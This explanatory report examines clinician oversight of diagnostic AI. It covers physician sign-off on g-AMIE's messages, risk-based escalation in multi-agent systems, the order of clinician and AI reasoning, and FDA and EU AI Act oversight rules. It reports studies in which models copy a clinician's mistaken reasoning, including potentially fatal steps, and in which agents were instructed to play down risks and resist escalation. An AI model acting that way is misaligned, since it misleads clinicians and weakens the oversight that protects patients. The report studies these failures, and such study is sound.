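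The totals are weak evidence that reviewers relied too much on g-AMIE. Its leading diagnosis was wrong in 11 cases, but reviewers asked for a follow-up consultation in only four, so at least seven cases with a wrong leading diagnosis ended in an approved message. Reviewers may have corrected some of these first. In six of the 11, the right condition was still on the list of possibilities, so further tests might have revealed it. The 13 diagnoses that became worse suggest the opposite problem, that reviewers changed things they should have left alone.

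The independent physicians, who knew the correct diagnosis, rated the reviewer's final decision as appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases, although both they and the reviewers were experienced. In another 43.3%, they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately, and that some of these messages should have gone out unchanged.

### An approved message that left out the ibuprofen

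One published case closely resembles our patient's. An actor played a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain who had vomited twice in a week. When g-AMIE asked about medicines, she said she took omeprazole for heartburn and ibuprofen for headaches. It followed up on the dose and effect of the omeprazole but not on the ibuprofen, which it also left out of its closing summary.

In reply to g-AMIE's final question, about whether anything had been missed, the woman said that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, a sign of bleeding. This closing check was useful because none of the earlier questions had brought that out. The note correctly listed a peptic ulcer as the first diagnosis and recommended an urgent endoscopy and a drug to suppress stomach acid.

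But the note cited her family history, diet and past smoking as reasons an ulcer was likely, and not her ibuprofen use. The message advised her to avoid spicy and greasy food, large meals and alcohol. It did not tell her to stop taking ibuprofen, which can cause ulcers and make them bleed.

The reviewing physician added a sensible warning to go to hospital if the vomiting returned, then approved the message. She missed the ibuprofen, which was in the transcript on the same screen. This is only one case, and a busy physician might have missed it in her own consultation too. The case would still count as a success under most scoring methods, because the diagnosis was right and the physician had improved the message.

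### Authority without the interview

Sign-off keeps the physician in charge of the advice. She must approve the draft before any of it reaches the patient, which gives her more control than a right to object afterwards. Reviewers in the trial were told to act as if they were responsible for the outcome, regardless of what the law might require of them.

The physician's judgement depends on a conversation that g-AMIE conducted. Once g-AMIE has a list of possible diagnoses, it chooses questions to tell them apart, so the transcript has most detail on the conditions already on the list. The physician can check the note against the transcript, but she can't check either against the patient, and the transcript doesn't record whether the patient looked pale or winced when moving. She also reads the AI's assessment, possibly before forming her own, and that order may affect what she concludes.

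Reviewers find it harder to spot a question g-AMIE failed to ask than a wrong answer. Each scenario had a list of ten "red flag" items that might point to a serious condition. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them on average, more than either human group. Vedadi and colleagues do not expect even a good clinician to ask about all ten, but the reviewer still has to decide whether any of the missing items matter for the patient.

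A reviewer with one unanswered question had to approve the message without the answer or request a whole follow-up consultation. With only these two choices, a reviewer may be tempted to approve. In interviews after the trial, seven of the reviewers said they wanted more options, such as phoning the patient, ordering a laboratory test or sending the patient straight to emergency care.

### The case for reviewing later

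The design's main attraction is that it saves physicians time. Reviewing g-AMIE's work took about 40% less time than physicians had needed for full text consultations in an earlier study. If each of the 6.7% of patients sent for follow-up then needed a full consultation, the saving would fall to about a third. That would still be large, but the comparison is between two separate studies, and because typing to a patient is slower than talking, the saving over an ordinary appointment could be much smaller.

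The physician can also do the review when it suits her. Vedadi and colleagues contrast this with Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan, which requires a physician to rate every reply within 15 minutes, so the number of patients who can use it at once depends on how many physicians are on duty. g-AMIE can interview patients before a physician is free and queue their cases for review, though a patient who is bleeding should not have to wait in that queue.

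Physicians already supervise colleagues in a similar way, for example by co-signing prescriptions that nurse practitioners propose. But a physician who works with the same nurse practitioner for years learns her strengths and weaknesses, and can ask her what she noticed about a patient. The reviewers in the trial did not know whose work they were reading and could not question the author.

Some interviewed reviewers found editing mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and billing staff at once. They also complained about long paragraphs in g-AMIE's notes. Shorter notes would be easier to review but could leave out the detail that would have made the reviewer suspicious.

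### AMIE with real patients

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE with 100 patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. This version was a single agent running on Gemini 2.5 models, and it told patients about possible diagnoses directly. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it. Within five days, patients saw their usual kind of clinician, who received the transcript and a summary.

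The study therefore did not test sign-off at a distance, because the clinician still questioned the patient and could examine them, while a g-AMIE reviewer does neither. The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation, but with only 100 conversations, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be about 3%. The study also excluded pregnant patients, emergencies and mental health complaints.

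In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians reported having had no chance to review the transcript or summary before the appointment. Research staff emailed these outside the clinic's record system, so better software might solve much of the problem. Patients in this study still had a full appointment, but under sign-off, an unread transcript would mean that nobody had properly considered the case.

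In 57% of the other 44 surveys, clinicians said AMIE's conversation had definitely or probably changed what they did. In interviews, they described spending less of the visit gathering information and more of it verifying what AMIE had gathered. This could free time for the patient or narrow the questions clinicians ask. The supervising physicians warned about over-reliance and clinicians settling too early on AMIE's diagnosis, but the study did not measure either.

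Accepting AMIE's first suggestion every time would have been a mistake. Eight weeks later, a review of the records found that its leading diagnosis matched the final one in 55 of 98 patients, while its full list of up to seven diagnoses included the final one in 88.

Even these figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy. For 52 patients, no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so it depended on clinicians' judgement, and the treating clinician may have read AMIE's list. If the list influenced her, AMIE would get credit for agreement it had helped to cause. AMIE did tend to be more accurate for these patients, but that may be because their problems were more straightforward.

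### Sending only some cases to a person

g-AMIE's physician reviews every case. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, describe a system in which agents check one another and pass only some cases to a person. One agent recruits medical roles to suit the case, and another assigns them to up to three tiers, modelled on nurses, physicians and specialists. Each agent gives a risk level from low to critical, a confidence score, its reasons, and a yes or no on whether to escalate.

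A case can move up a tier if any agent in its current tier calls for escalation or the tier agrees to escalate. The next tier may accept the case or send it back with feedback. A final agent reads all the opinions and writes the assessment. The system can also ask for a human clinician, and Kim and colleagues found that these requests often came with high confidence. When agents asked for a clinician despite being more than 90% confident, they had mostly rated the risk as high or critical.

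It makes sense to call in a clinician based on risk rather than the agents' confidence, because a confident mistake about a dangerous drug can do more harm than an uncertain answer about a rash. Confidence alone would also be a poor trigger, since in the Boston study AMIE's confidence rose during conversations whether or not its final diagnosis was right. But the clinician then has to be willing to overrule highly confident agents in the cases where a mistake would be most serious. She also has to get to know a patient she has not met and check whether the agents missed anything besides the risk they flagged.

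Suppose agents handle 1,000 cases and get 50 wrong. If a physician reviews every case quickly and catches half of the errors, 25 remain. If the agents instead escalate only 100 cases, including 30 of the errors, she has more time for each case. She catches 80% of those 30, or 24, so 26 of the 50 errors remain. The two methods are about equally safe, but she reviews a tenth as many cases with the second.

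In general, selective escalation removes more errors than full review if

s × c > f

where s is the share of errors that the agents escalate, c is the share of those that the physician catches, and f is the share she would catch by reviewing everything. If the agents have a blind spot in common and escalate only 15 of the 50 errors, she catches 12 at the same rate, and 38 remain. More time and skill on her part can't make up for this, because even a perfect reviewer would leave the 35 errors that never reached her.

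Kim and colleagues found that removing the first tier's agents lowered safety scores more than removing those of any other tier. Using the strongest models only in the first tier worked almost as well as using them in every tier. When the researchers told some agents to play down risks and resist escalation, the scores fell, but less than those of MDAgents and MedAgents.

Using 2025 models, the system beat the alternatives on four of five safety benchmarks. In a separate test, feedback from clinicians raised its accuracy on medical triage scenarios from 40% to 60% without making correct answers wrong. Human review had a better result here than the edits in the g-AMIE study, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. The benchmarks also don't measure how clinicians would respond to escalations on a busy ward, where too many unnecessary ones could get them into the habit of approving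 quickly.

The clinician would also get a skewed view of the system, with little idea how the agents perform on routine cases. In the hypothetical example, the agents are wrong in 30% of the cases she sees and about 2% of those she never sees. A hospital could check the routine cases by asking physicians to review a random sample of those that were not escalated. But 100 of them would contain only about two errors, so a reliable estimate of the error rate would require many more.

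For our patient with the bleeding ulcer, the agents would probably rate restarting apixaban as high risk and call the doctor. If none of them had noticed the ibuprofen, the escalation would be about the risks of stroke and bleeding, and the doctor would have to find the ibuprofen herself. Another patient who takes ibuprofen but has only mild stomach pain might be rated low risk, and then no doctor would see the case.

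## Whether the clinician or the AI should reason first

The physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's work could read its assessment before forming their own. Clinicians could instead commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they answered first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This trial used a single model, and the other experiments on the order of advice also used single systems, not panels of agents.

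### A trial of both orders

Everett and colleagues built their system by writing detailed instructions for GPT-4, which is now an old model. In December 2024 and January 2025, 70 American physicians used it on up to six written cases in an hour. Almost all worked in internal medicine, and 39 were still in training.

In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted each case into the system and could read its five possible diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before writing their own answers. In the clinician-first group, 43 physicians first answered without the AI, using ordinary resources such as PubMed or Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its analysis, and kept or revised their answers.

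The system also combined the two opinions in a table, which showed whether the clinician, the AI or both had proposed each diagnosis, with a short critique of the evidence for and against. The clinician-first group saw this table automatically, while the AI-first group could choose to open it, so the groups differed in more than whether the clinician or the AI went first. Both groups could then question the system about any point.

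Physicians scored each answer out of 19 without knowing which group it came from. Fifteen points were for naming three plausible diagnoses and the findings for and against each. The other four were for the final diagnosis and the next steps.

| | Cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with ordinary resources | 146 | 75% |
| Clinician first, then AI | 146 | 82% |
| AI first, then clinician | 108 | 85% |
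| AI alone | 30 | 87% (90% in the paper's abstract) |

The first row shows the clinician-first group's answers before the group saw the AI's. The group improved by 6.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 9.6) after seeing the AI's answers, but some of this may have come from looking at the case a second time, since no group reconsidered its answers without AI.

The difference between the two orders was 3.0 points in favour of AI first (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6, p = 0.22). Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference. Judging by the width of the confidence interval, they would have needed about five times as many physicians for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

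The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the clinician-first group (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the four points for the final diagnosis and next steps. This result deserves a follow-up because these decisions affect patients most directly, but it was one of several secondary comparisons. The AI-first group also took slightly less time per case (631 seconds compared with 688), but this difference was statistically clear only after the researchers excluded six clinician-first physicians who had not followed the instructions.

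After clinicians in the clinician-first group saw the AI's opinion, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, so the trial can't show which order makes clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. This is a serious gap because the main reason to have clinicians answer first is to help them resist wrong advice.

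### When the AI follows the clinician

The clinician-first group was supposed to get an independent second opinion. The AI had instructions to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but those answers were already in its prompt.

Everett and colleagues checked 58 of the AI's analyses, half from each group, against diagnoses that clinicians had written on their own. The AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 3% of analyses when it had not seen the clinician's answers, and in 48% when it had. For next steps, complete overlap rose from 24% to 52%. The sample covered only two of the six written cases, but the gap in diagnoses is much too large to be due to chance.

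When the AI's recommendation matches the clinician's, it may therefore just be repeating her own answer. Nearly all participants in both groups said the AI's recommendations made them more confident, but in the clinician-first group some of that confidence had little basis.

Some of the same researchers examined this problem in newer models. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 published hospital cases to 21 versions of eight models, run at various settings. Each version analysed the cases first without clinician input, then with an expert's reasoning, and then with the reasoning of an invented clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis.

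With the expert's reasoning, the share of AI answers that included the correct diagnosis rose by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of this increase probably came from copying, because the expert's list contained the correct diagnosis. With the mistaken reasoning, the share fell by an average of 5.4 points. It fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o but hardly at all for Gemini 3 Pro, a late-2025 model.

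The mistaken clinician also proposed harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78% of those that medical experts had judged potentially fatal. At their highest reasoning settings, GPT-5 repeated 26% and Gemini 3 Pro 11%. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and found that keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs would cut the average share of these steps repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%. In three newer models, telling the AI that the clinician was unsure also restored the diagnostic accuracy lost to mistaken reasoning.

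A more direct solution is for the program to withhold the clinician's answer until the AI has finished its analysis. In a multi-agent system, every specialist agent would have to write its opinion without the clinician's plan, and only the orchestrator would receive both the plan and the opinions. If even one specialist agent received the plan early, it could repeat the clinician's mistake in the discussion, and the mistake would look like the agent's own finding.

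### Cognitive forcing and its costs

Asking for the clinician's answer first is one form of cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms with 199 non-clinicians recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong.

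Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs worked differently:

- **On demand:** participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- **Update:** participants answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** participants waited 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

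The table shows how well people identified the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing cut over-reliance by a quarter, but on questions where the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that forcing lowered accuracy when the AI was right. Based on the published averages, accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to about 67%, so participants seem to have made less use of good advice too.

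The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over a 30-second delay.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 vs. 2.64 out of 5). They also liked them slightly less (3.62 vs. 3.78), though this difference was not statistically clear, and found the task about equally difficult. Across all the designs, people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. A hospital that chooses an interface based on staff preference could therefore end up with the one that protects patients least.

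The benefit also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 2% of the time without forcing and 11% with it. For everyone else, the rates were 3% and 6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Clinicians who answered first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the order with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's results together with the X-ray, and the other recorded provisional answers before seeing the results.

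The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their answers, and they found the AI less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Answering first did not make them slower overall.

A doctor who has written down an answer may feel she has to defend it. That was a disadvantage in this experiment, because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists. But the group that saw the AI's results immediately gained only slightly in accuracy, because it also followed more of the AI's errors. The order made little difference to how much the AI influenced the radiologists on findings that could threaten the animal's life, perhaps because they checked those findings more carefully.

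*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern. Its system, PULSE, is a single agent that proposes diagnoses, searches for publications about them and revises its list. Five junior specialists diagnosed 82 difficult hormone disorders alone, then again after seeing PULSE's answers. Another three junior specialists and three residents had its answers from the start.

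Accuracy was similar for specialists who answered before seeing PULSE's answer (47.6% to 56.1% of cases right at the end) and those who had PULSE from the start (45.1% to 59.8%). But the doctors who answered first ended up closer to PULSE. The doctor was right and PULSE wrong, or the reverse, in only 6.1% to 14.6% of their cases, compared with 12.2% to 36.6% for the other group. This may be because PULSE's answer was the only new information the first group had when they looked at a case again.

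This is weak evidence against answering first, because the groups were tiny and made up of different people, and only one included residents. The dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues favours answering first. According to Columbia DBMI, its physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before making their own judgement, especially if it came with a written explanation.

Clinicians who answer before seeing the AI's advice probably defer to it less, but this improves accuracy only if they reject mainly the wrong advice. Forcing designs don't help them identify the wrong advice, because they impose the same delay or extra step on every case. The traffic light in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is more selective because it signals which cases deserve more suspicion, and physicians who saw it scored higher without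 having to answer first.

### Criticism or evidence instead of a recommendation

An AI system can also look for faults in a plan the clinician has written, without recommending one of its own. Everett and colleagues cite programs from 1983 that did this, including ATTENDING, which critiqued a physician's management plan. Their own system also critiques the clinician's diagnoses, but it supplies a competing answer that she can simply adopt.

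Another option is for the AI to set out the evidence for and against each possibility and leave the choice to the clinician. In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025) discuss a proposal of this kind by Miller, called hypothesis-driven support. They designed an experiment in which clinicians and medical students see two competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive justification. Either a single system presents both diagnoses, or two systems each argue for one, like a panel of two agents that must disagree.

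Fregosi and colleagues were still collecting data and reported no results. Their results will also be hard to interpret, because every participant does five cases with an ordinary recommendation before doing five with competing diagnoses, so any improvement could come from practice rather than from the competing diagnoses. They plan to measure whether participants feel the decision was their own, which most experiments ignore, but a doctor can feel fully in charge of a decision she has barely thought about.

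Some evidence suggests that clinicians would use information in this form. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* reports that clinicians who thought aloud while working used separate pieces of AI information to interpret measurements, assess the patient, and form and evaluate treatment plans. But some resisted having any AI-based information in the process.

Our patient with the bleeding ulcer shows how the designs would differ with a panel of four agents. Suppose her doctor's own plan is to restart apixaban at full dose on day ten.

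| Design | What the agents do | What the doctor does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | Recommend a full dose on day seven | Reads the recommendation, then decides | Day seven becomes her starting point |
| Clinician first | Write their recommendation without seeing her plan | Writes her plan, then compares the two | She defends day ten because she wrote it |
| AI as critic | Look for faults in her plan | Writes her plan, then answers the objections | They correct details of a plan that is wrong as a whole |
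| Evidence for and against | Two argue for day seven and two for waiting until her creatinine settles | Weighs the arguments and chooses | The best option is not among those they argue about |

With the first two designs, the doctor compares dates and doses, and both plans could leave out the ibuprofen. The critic is more likely to reveal it. The nephrology agent would object that her plan ignores the rising creatinine. The pharmacology agent might point out that the plan doesn't identify the cause of the ulcer, and suggest asking about painkillers bought without a prescription. It can make this suggestion even if its case summary omits the ibuprofen, and the doctor can then ask the patient.

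Agents that have to find faults will find some in every plan. If four agents each raise three objections to a good plan, the doctor will soon learn to skip them. The designers could require each agent to raise only its most serious objection and to say when it has none, but this would depend on the model's judgement of what is serious.

A different problem with presenting both sides is that agents can argue equally fluently for a good option and a poor one, so a doctor may think the evidence is evenly balanced when it isn't. Two well-argued options can also look like the only ones, though for our patient neither date is safe while she keeps taking ibuprofen. The list of five diagnoses may have had this effect on the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment.

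### If the AI does better alone

All these designs assume that more judgement from the clinician is a good thing. If the AI makes better decisions alone than a clinician does with its help, asking her to use more judgement could lower accuracy and harm patients.

The best-known evidence is a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues. Access to GPT-4 did not clearly improve physicians' scores, although the model alone scored much better. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* adds that the 50 physicians, 24 of them residents, did not save significant time with it either.

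Tanner reports that in a Harvard-led study in 2026, OpenAI's o1-preview matched or surpassed well-trained physicians in emergency triage scenarios, choosing diagnostic tests and managing cases. o1-preview was released in 2024, so current models may do better. As Tanner describes it, the study compared AI with doctors, so it supports the claim that AI can outperform them but doesn't show what happens when they work together.

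According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described a chest X-ray study of 227 radiologists, 78% of whom were less accurate than an AI model on one common measure. The AI's help did not improve their performance on average, which he thought was because they gave its output too little weight. He proposed that AI should read the cases it is confident about and clinicians the rest, with AI help shown only when the clinician is unsure.

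The formula for joint accuracy shows why the objection becomes stronger as AI improves. Suppose that a clinician is right 80% of the time when she sets the advice aside, and let p be the share of wrong advice she rejects and q the share of right advice she rejects. Her involvement raises accuracy above the AI's own only if

(1 − a) × 0.8 × p > a × 0.2 × q

where a is the AI's accuracy. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, she has to reject wrong advice at least 2.25 times as often as right advice. At 95%, she has to reject it 4.75 times as often. If she rejects a fifth of the right advice, she would have to reject 95% of the wrong advice just to break even.

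### What clinicians may still add

One reply is that written cases leave out much of a doctor's work. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial received a preselected set of history, examination findings and test results, whereas on a ward someone has to question and examine the patient and decide which tests to order. Everett and colleagues add that language models may have an advantage on written cases because they were trained on similar texts.

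This reply is fair, but it is weaker now that AMIE has taken histories from real patients. AMIE still can't press on an abdomen, and g-AMIE did not follow up on the ibuprofen its patient mentioned. A clinician's most valuable contribution may therefore be the facts she finds. Our doctor could read the nurse's note and add the ibuprofen to the record before the panel starts, but withhold her own conclusion so that the agents don't copy it.

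Another reply is that clinicians can learn to use advice better, or that designers can make advice easier to use well. Everett and colleagues tested a customised system with the same cases and scoring as the 2024 trial, in which physicians using ordinary GPT-4 scored 76%. Physicians using the customised system scored 82% and 85%. Physicians without AI scored about 75% in both trials, so the higher scores were not simply due to the newer group being better at diagnosis.

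Everett and colleagues credit the design of their system, but the two groups also differed in experience. About a third of the earlier participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% of the later ones. Qazi and colleagues' trial of physicians trained to use AI showed that training also has limits.

Even with the customised system, clinicians did not outperform the AI. The remaining gap was not statistically significant, but a comparison with only 30 AI answers could easily miss a real difference. In Huang and colleagues' study, the best resident working with PULSE got 62.2% of cases right, compared with 57.3% for PULSE alone. The difference was four cases, and this was the best result among several doctors.

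The most important reply is that average accuracy gives every error equal weight. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong, five of them dangerously. A physician reviews all 1,000 and corrects four of the dangerous errors and six of the others, but changes 30 right answers to wrong ones that do little harm. Accuracy falls from 95% to 93%, but dangerous errors fall from five to one, and most patients would probably prefer that result.

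The numbers are invented, and the opposite could also happen. Fogliato and colleagues' finding about life-threatening conditions gives some hope that clinicians judge more independently when the stakes are high. But in Everett and colleagues' trial, AI help mainly reduced the number of very low scores, which suggests that it prevented some of the clinicians' worst mistakes. Neither experiment measured whether the clinician or the AI catches rare, dangerous errors. To find out, researchers would have to grade errors by severity and include enough cases for the most severe errors to occur.

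## Legal requirements for independent review by a clinician

The law relies on clinicians to check an AI's advice, whether or not they improve on its answers. In the United States, some software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In the European Union, the AI Act will require developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, starting on 2 August 2028 for medical devices. Neither rule deals specifically with panels of agents.

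### The American exemption

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments or monitors.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
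4. It is intended to let her independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

Diagnostic or treatment software that fails any of these criteria is a device, and it may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it goes on sale. The exemption therefore substitutes the doctor's review for the regulator's. If the doctor doesn't review the advice, it may reach the patient without any independent check.

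*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how FDA interprets the criteria. FDA issued the guidance on 6 January and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. It is not binding, and developers may satisfy the law in other ways.

The first two criteria would probably not be an obstacle for the panel advising on our patient with the bleeding ulcer. FDA treats a single blood result as medical information, but a series of measurements can count as a pattern. For example, software that estimates the size of a heart attack from a day's troponin readings is a device. However, FDA says software that interprets a hospital patient's daily basic metabolic panel can qualify for the exemption. Those routine blood tests include creatinine, so three days of creatinine results should be acceptable too.

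### What the software has to show

To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- its purpose, intended users and intended patients
- the information it uses, how to obtain it and what quality it needs
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of studies that validated it
- relevant facts about the patient, including anything missing or unexpected in the record.

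FDA also wants developers to put the information that matters most for the decision first and avoid overloading the doctor.

Two of FDA's examples show how demanding this requirement is. In one, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, its labelling explains its purpose, and the doctor has time to consider its advice. It still doesn't meet the requirement because the doctor can't tell which facts it took from the record, whether the developers tested it on independent data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. In the other, software ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It doesn't meet the requirement because it doesn't provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

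Software for urgent decisions also fails the fourth criterion, because FDA thinks a doctor is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device. Our patient's doctor has several days to decide about apixaban, so the panel's advice is probably not time-critical. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA has not defined when a decision becomes time-critical. FDA's test also depends on the urgency of the decision, not the doctor's workload. A doctor with 40 non-urgent recommendations to review in one morning may have no more time for each than she would in an emergency.

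### Changes since 2022

The 2026 guidance replaced a stricter version from 2022.

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One specific recommendation | Made the software a device | FDA won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk score for a disease | Made the software a device | FDA won't enforce the rules for some scores, such as long-term cardiovascular risk |
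| Urgent decisions | Failed the third criterion | Fail the fourth criterion |
| Explanation of the method | Detailed disclosure | A summary suited to the user, with the most relevant information first |

Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA still thinks a single recommendation fails the third criterion. FDA has only chosen not to enforce the rules, and it could reverse that choice. They also note that FDA made these changes without asking for public comment.

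Covington observes that FDA does not explain how a developer should show that only one option is clinically appropriate. This matters for panels because agents that discuss a case until they agree will nearly always produce a single recommendation. Their agreement doesn't make the other options inappropriate. Our nephrology agent first advised waiting for the creatinine to stop rising, which suggests that at least one other option was reasonable.

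### Two versions of the same report

The developer could present our panel's work in two ways. The comparison below is an analysis of how FDA's guidance might apply, not an official ruling.

| FDA recommends showing | Report with consensus only | Report with sources and dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Information used | Nothing | Creatinine results and a medication list, with a note that the list covers prescribed drugs only |
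| Method and validation | "All four specialists agree" | An explanation that one language model wrote all four opinions, with results from tests on similar patients |
| Sources | Nothing | A guideline or study the doctor can open for each claim |
| Unknowns | Nothing | The cause of the ulcer, and nephrology's original objection to day seven |

The first report would probably fail the fourth criterion, for much the same reasons as the mammogram software. The doctor can't see which facts the agents used, so she can't tell that the ibuprofen is missing. Adding a link to the full transcript might not be enough, because FDA expects the most important information to come first.

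The second report is much more likely to meet the requirement, mainly because it includes more than sources and dissent. It could still fail without the validation results, and few developers have tested a panel of agents on real patients. The developer would also have to explain what influenced the recommendation, which is difficult because a language model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. FDA doesn't ask developers to show disagreement among agents, but an unresolved objection fits among the unknowns it wants doctors to see.

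Showing dissent could also help with the third criterion. A report that offers both day seven and waiting is a list of options, which FDA accepts. If it gives only day seven, the developer has to argue that no other date was appropriate, despite evidence to the contrary in the panel's log. The rule gives developers some incentive to preserve disagreement, although they could also satisfy it by adding a second option that no doctor would choose.

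Even the better report would not guarantee a real review. The fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to let doctors do, and FDA says only that developers may sometimes need to do usability testing. For example, the physician who approved g-AMIE's message missed the patient's mention of ibuprofen even though it was on the same screen.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

In the United States, software that a doctor can review may avoid device regulation. In the European Union, human oversight is an additional requirement for systems the law already classes as high-risk. These include AI medical devices that an independent body must assess before they go on sale.

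Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to supply a high-risk system in such a way that the person overseeing it can understand its capabilities and limits and stay aware of automation bias. That person must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system. One important limit of our panel is that all four specialists are the same model. A report that concealed this would arguably fall short of Article 14, because the doctor couldn't judge how much weight to give their agreement.

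Awareness alone is a weak safeguard against automation bias, and it did not protect the trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial. The power to override the AI is more useful, but it depends on the hospital as well as the software, because doctors who have to justify every override to a manager may soon stop overriding.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these requirements. Article 113 of the amended Act now sets a deadline of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, the deadline moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists medical devices among these products.

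According to Cooley, a developer that lawfully puts a type of system on the market before its deadline can keep selling that type under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. Developers of agent panels often switch to newer language models, so how long the old rules apply to them will depend largely on whether regulators count a new model as a significant change.

The details of the requirements may also change before 2028. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026), some AI Act requirements will not apply where medical device law already gives equal or better protection, and the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a separate Commission proposal to make device law the main framework for these products. Technical standards are also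 late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, mentions only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Developers therefore know the deadline but not exactly what oversight they will have to provide.

### When the doctor and the AI disagree

Both rules assume that a doctor will reject advice she thinks is wrong, but she may fear the consequences of doing so. The MPS Foundation, the research arm of the Medical Protection Society, funded Shared CAIRE, a British study of how AI advice affects clinicians. The Society supports doctors facing negligence claims. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports that clinicians held simulated consultations with actors about starting insulin or having a caesarean section, while a mock-up AI tool gave the clinicians varying amounts of information and direction.

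Both the clinicians and the actors worried about what would happen when the doctor and the AI disagreed, and they all expected the clinician to be liable regardless. A court might decide differently, but a doctor's beliefs about liability can affect her decisions.

A patient panel that reviewed the project's scenarios thought disagreement would make patients anxious and unsure whom to trust. Panel members also questioned the purpose of a tool whose advice the doctor doesn't follow. In one scenario, a patient came to harm after a decision on which national guidance was unclear. The panel expected the doctor to be blamed whether or not she had followed the AI's advice, but especially if she had rejected it.

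The project's researchers fear that doctors will defer to the AI to protect themselves. Suppose one treatment is right for 80% of similar patients and another for 20%, and the AI recommends the second. A doctor might follow the recommendation because it would be easier to defend, even though she thinks the treatment is worse. This differs from automation bias because she has already reached her own view. Better explanations, or an interface that asked for her answer first, wouldn't necessarily help her.

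The AI's recommendation is itself evidence, which the example leaves out. If the AI is right 80% of the time whichever treatment is correct, its recommendation makes the two treatments equally likely to be correct. Deference is a problem only if the doctor still prefers the first treatment after giving the AI's opinion proper weight.

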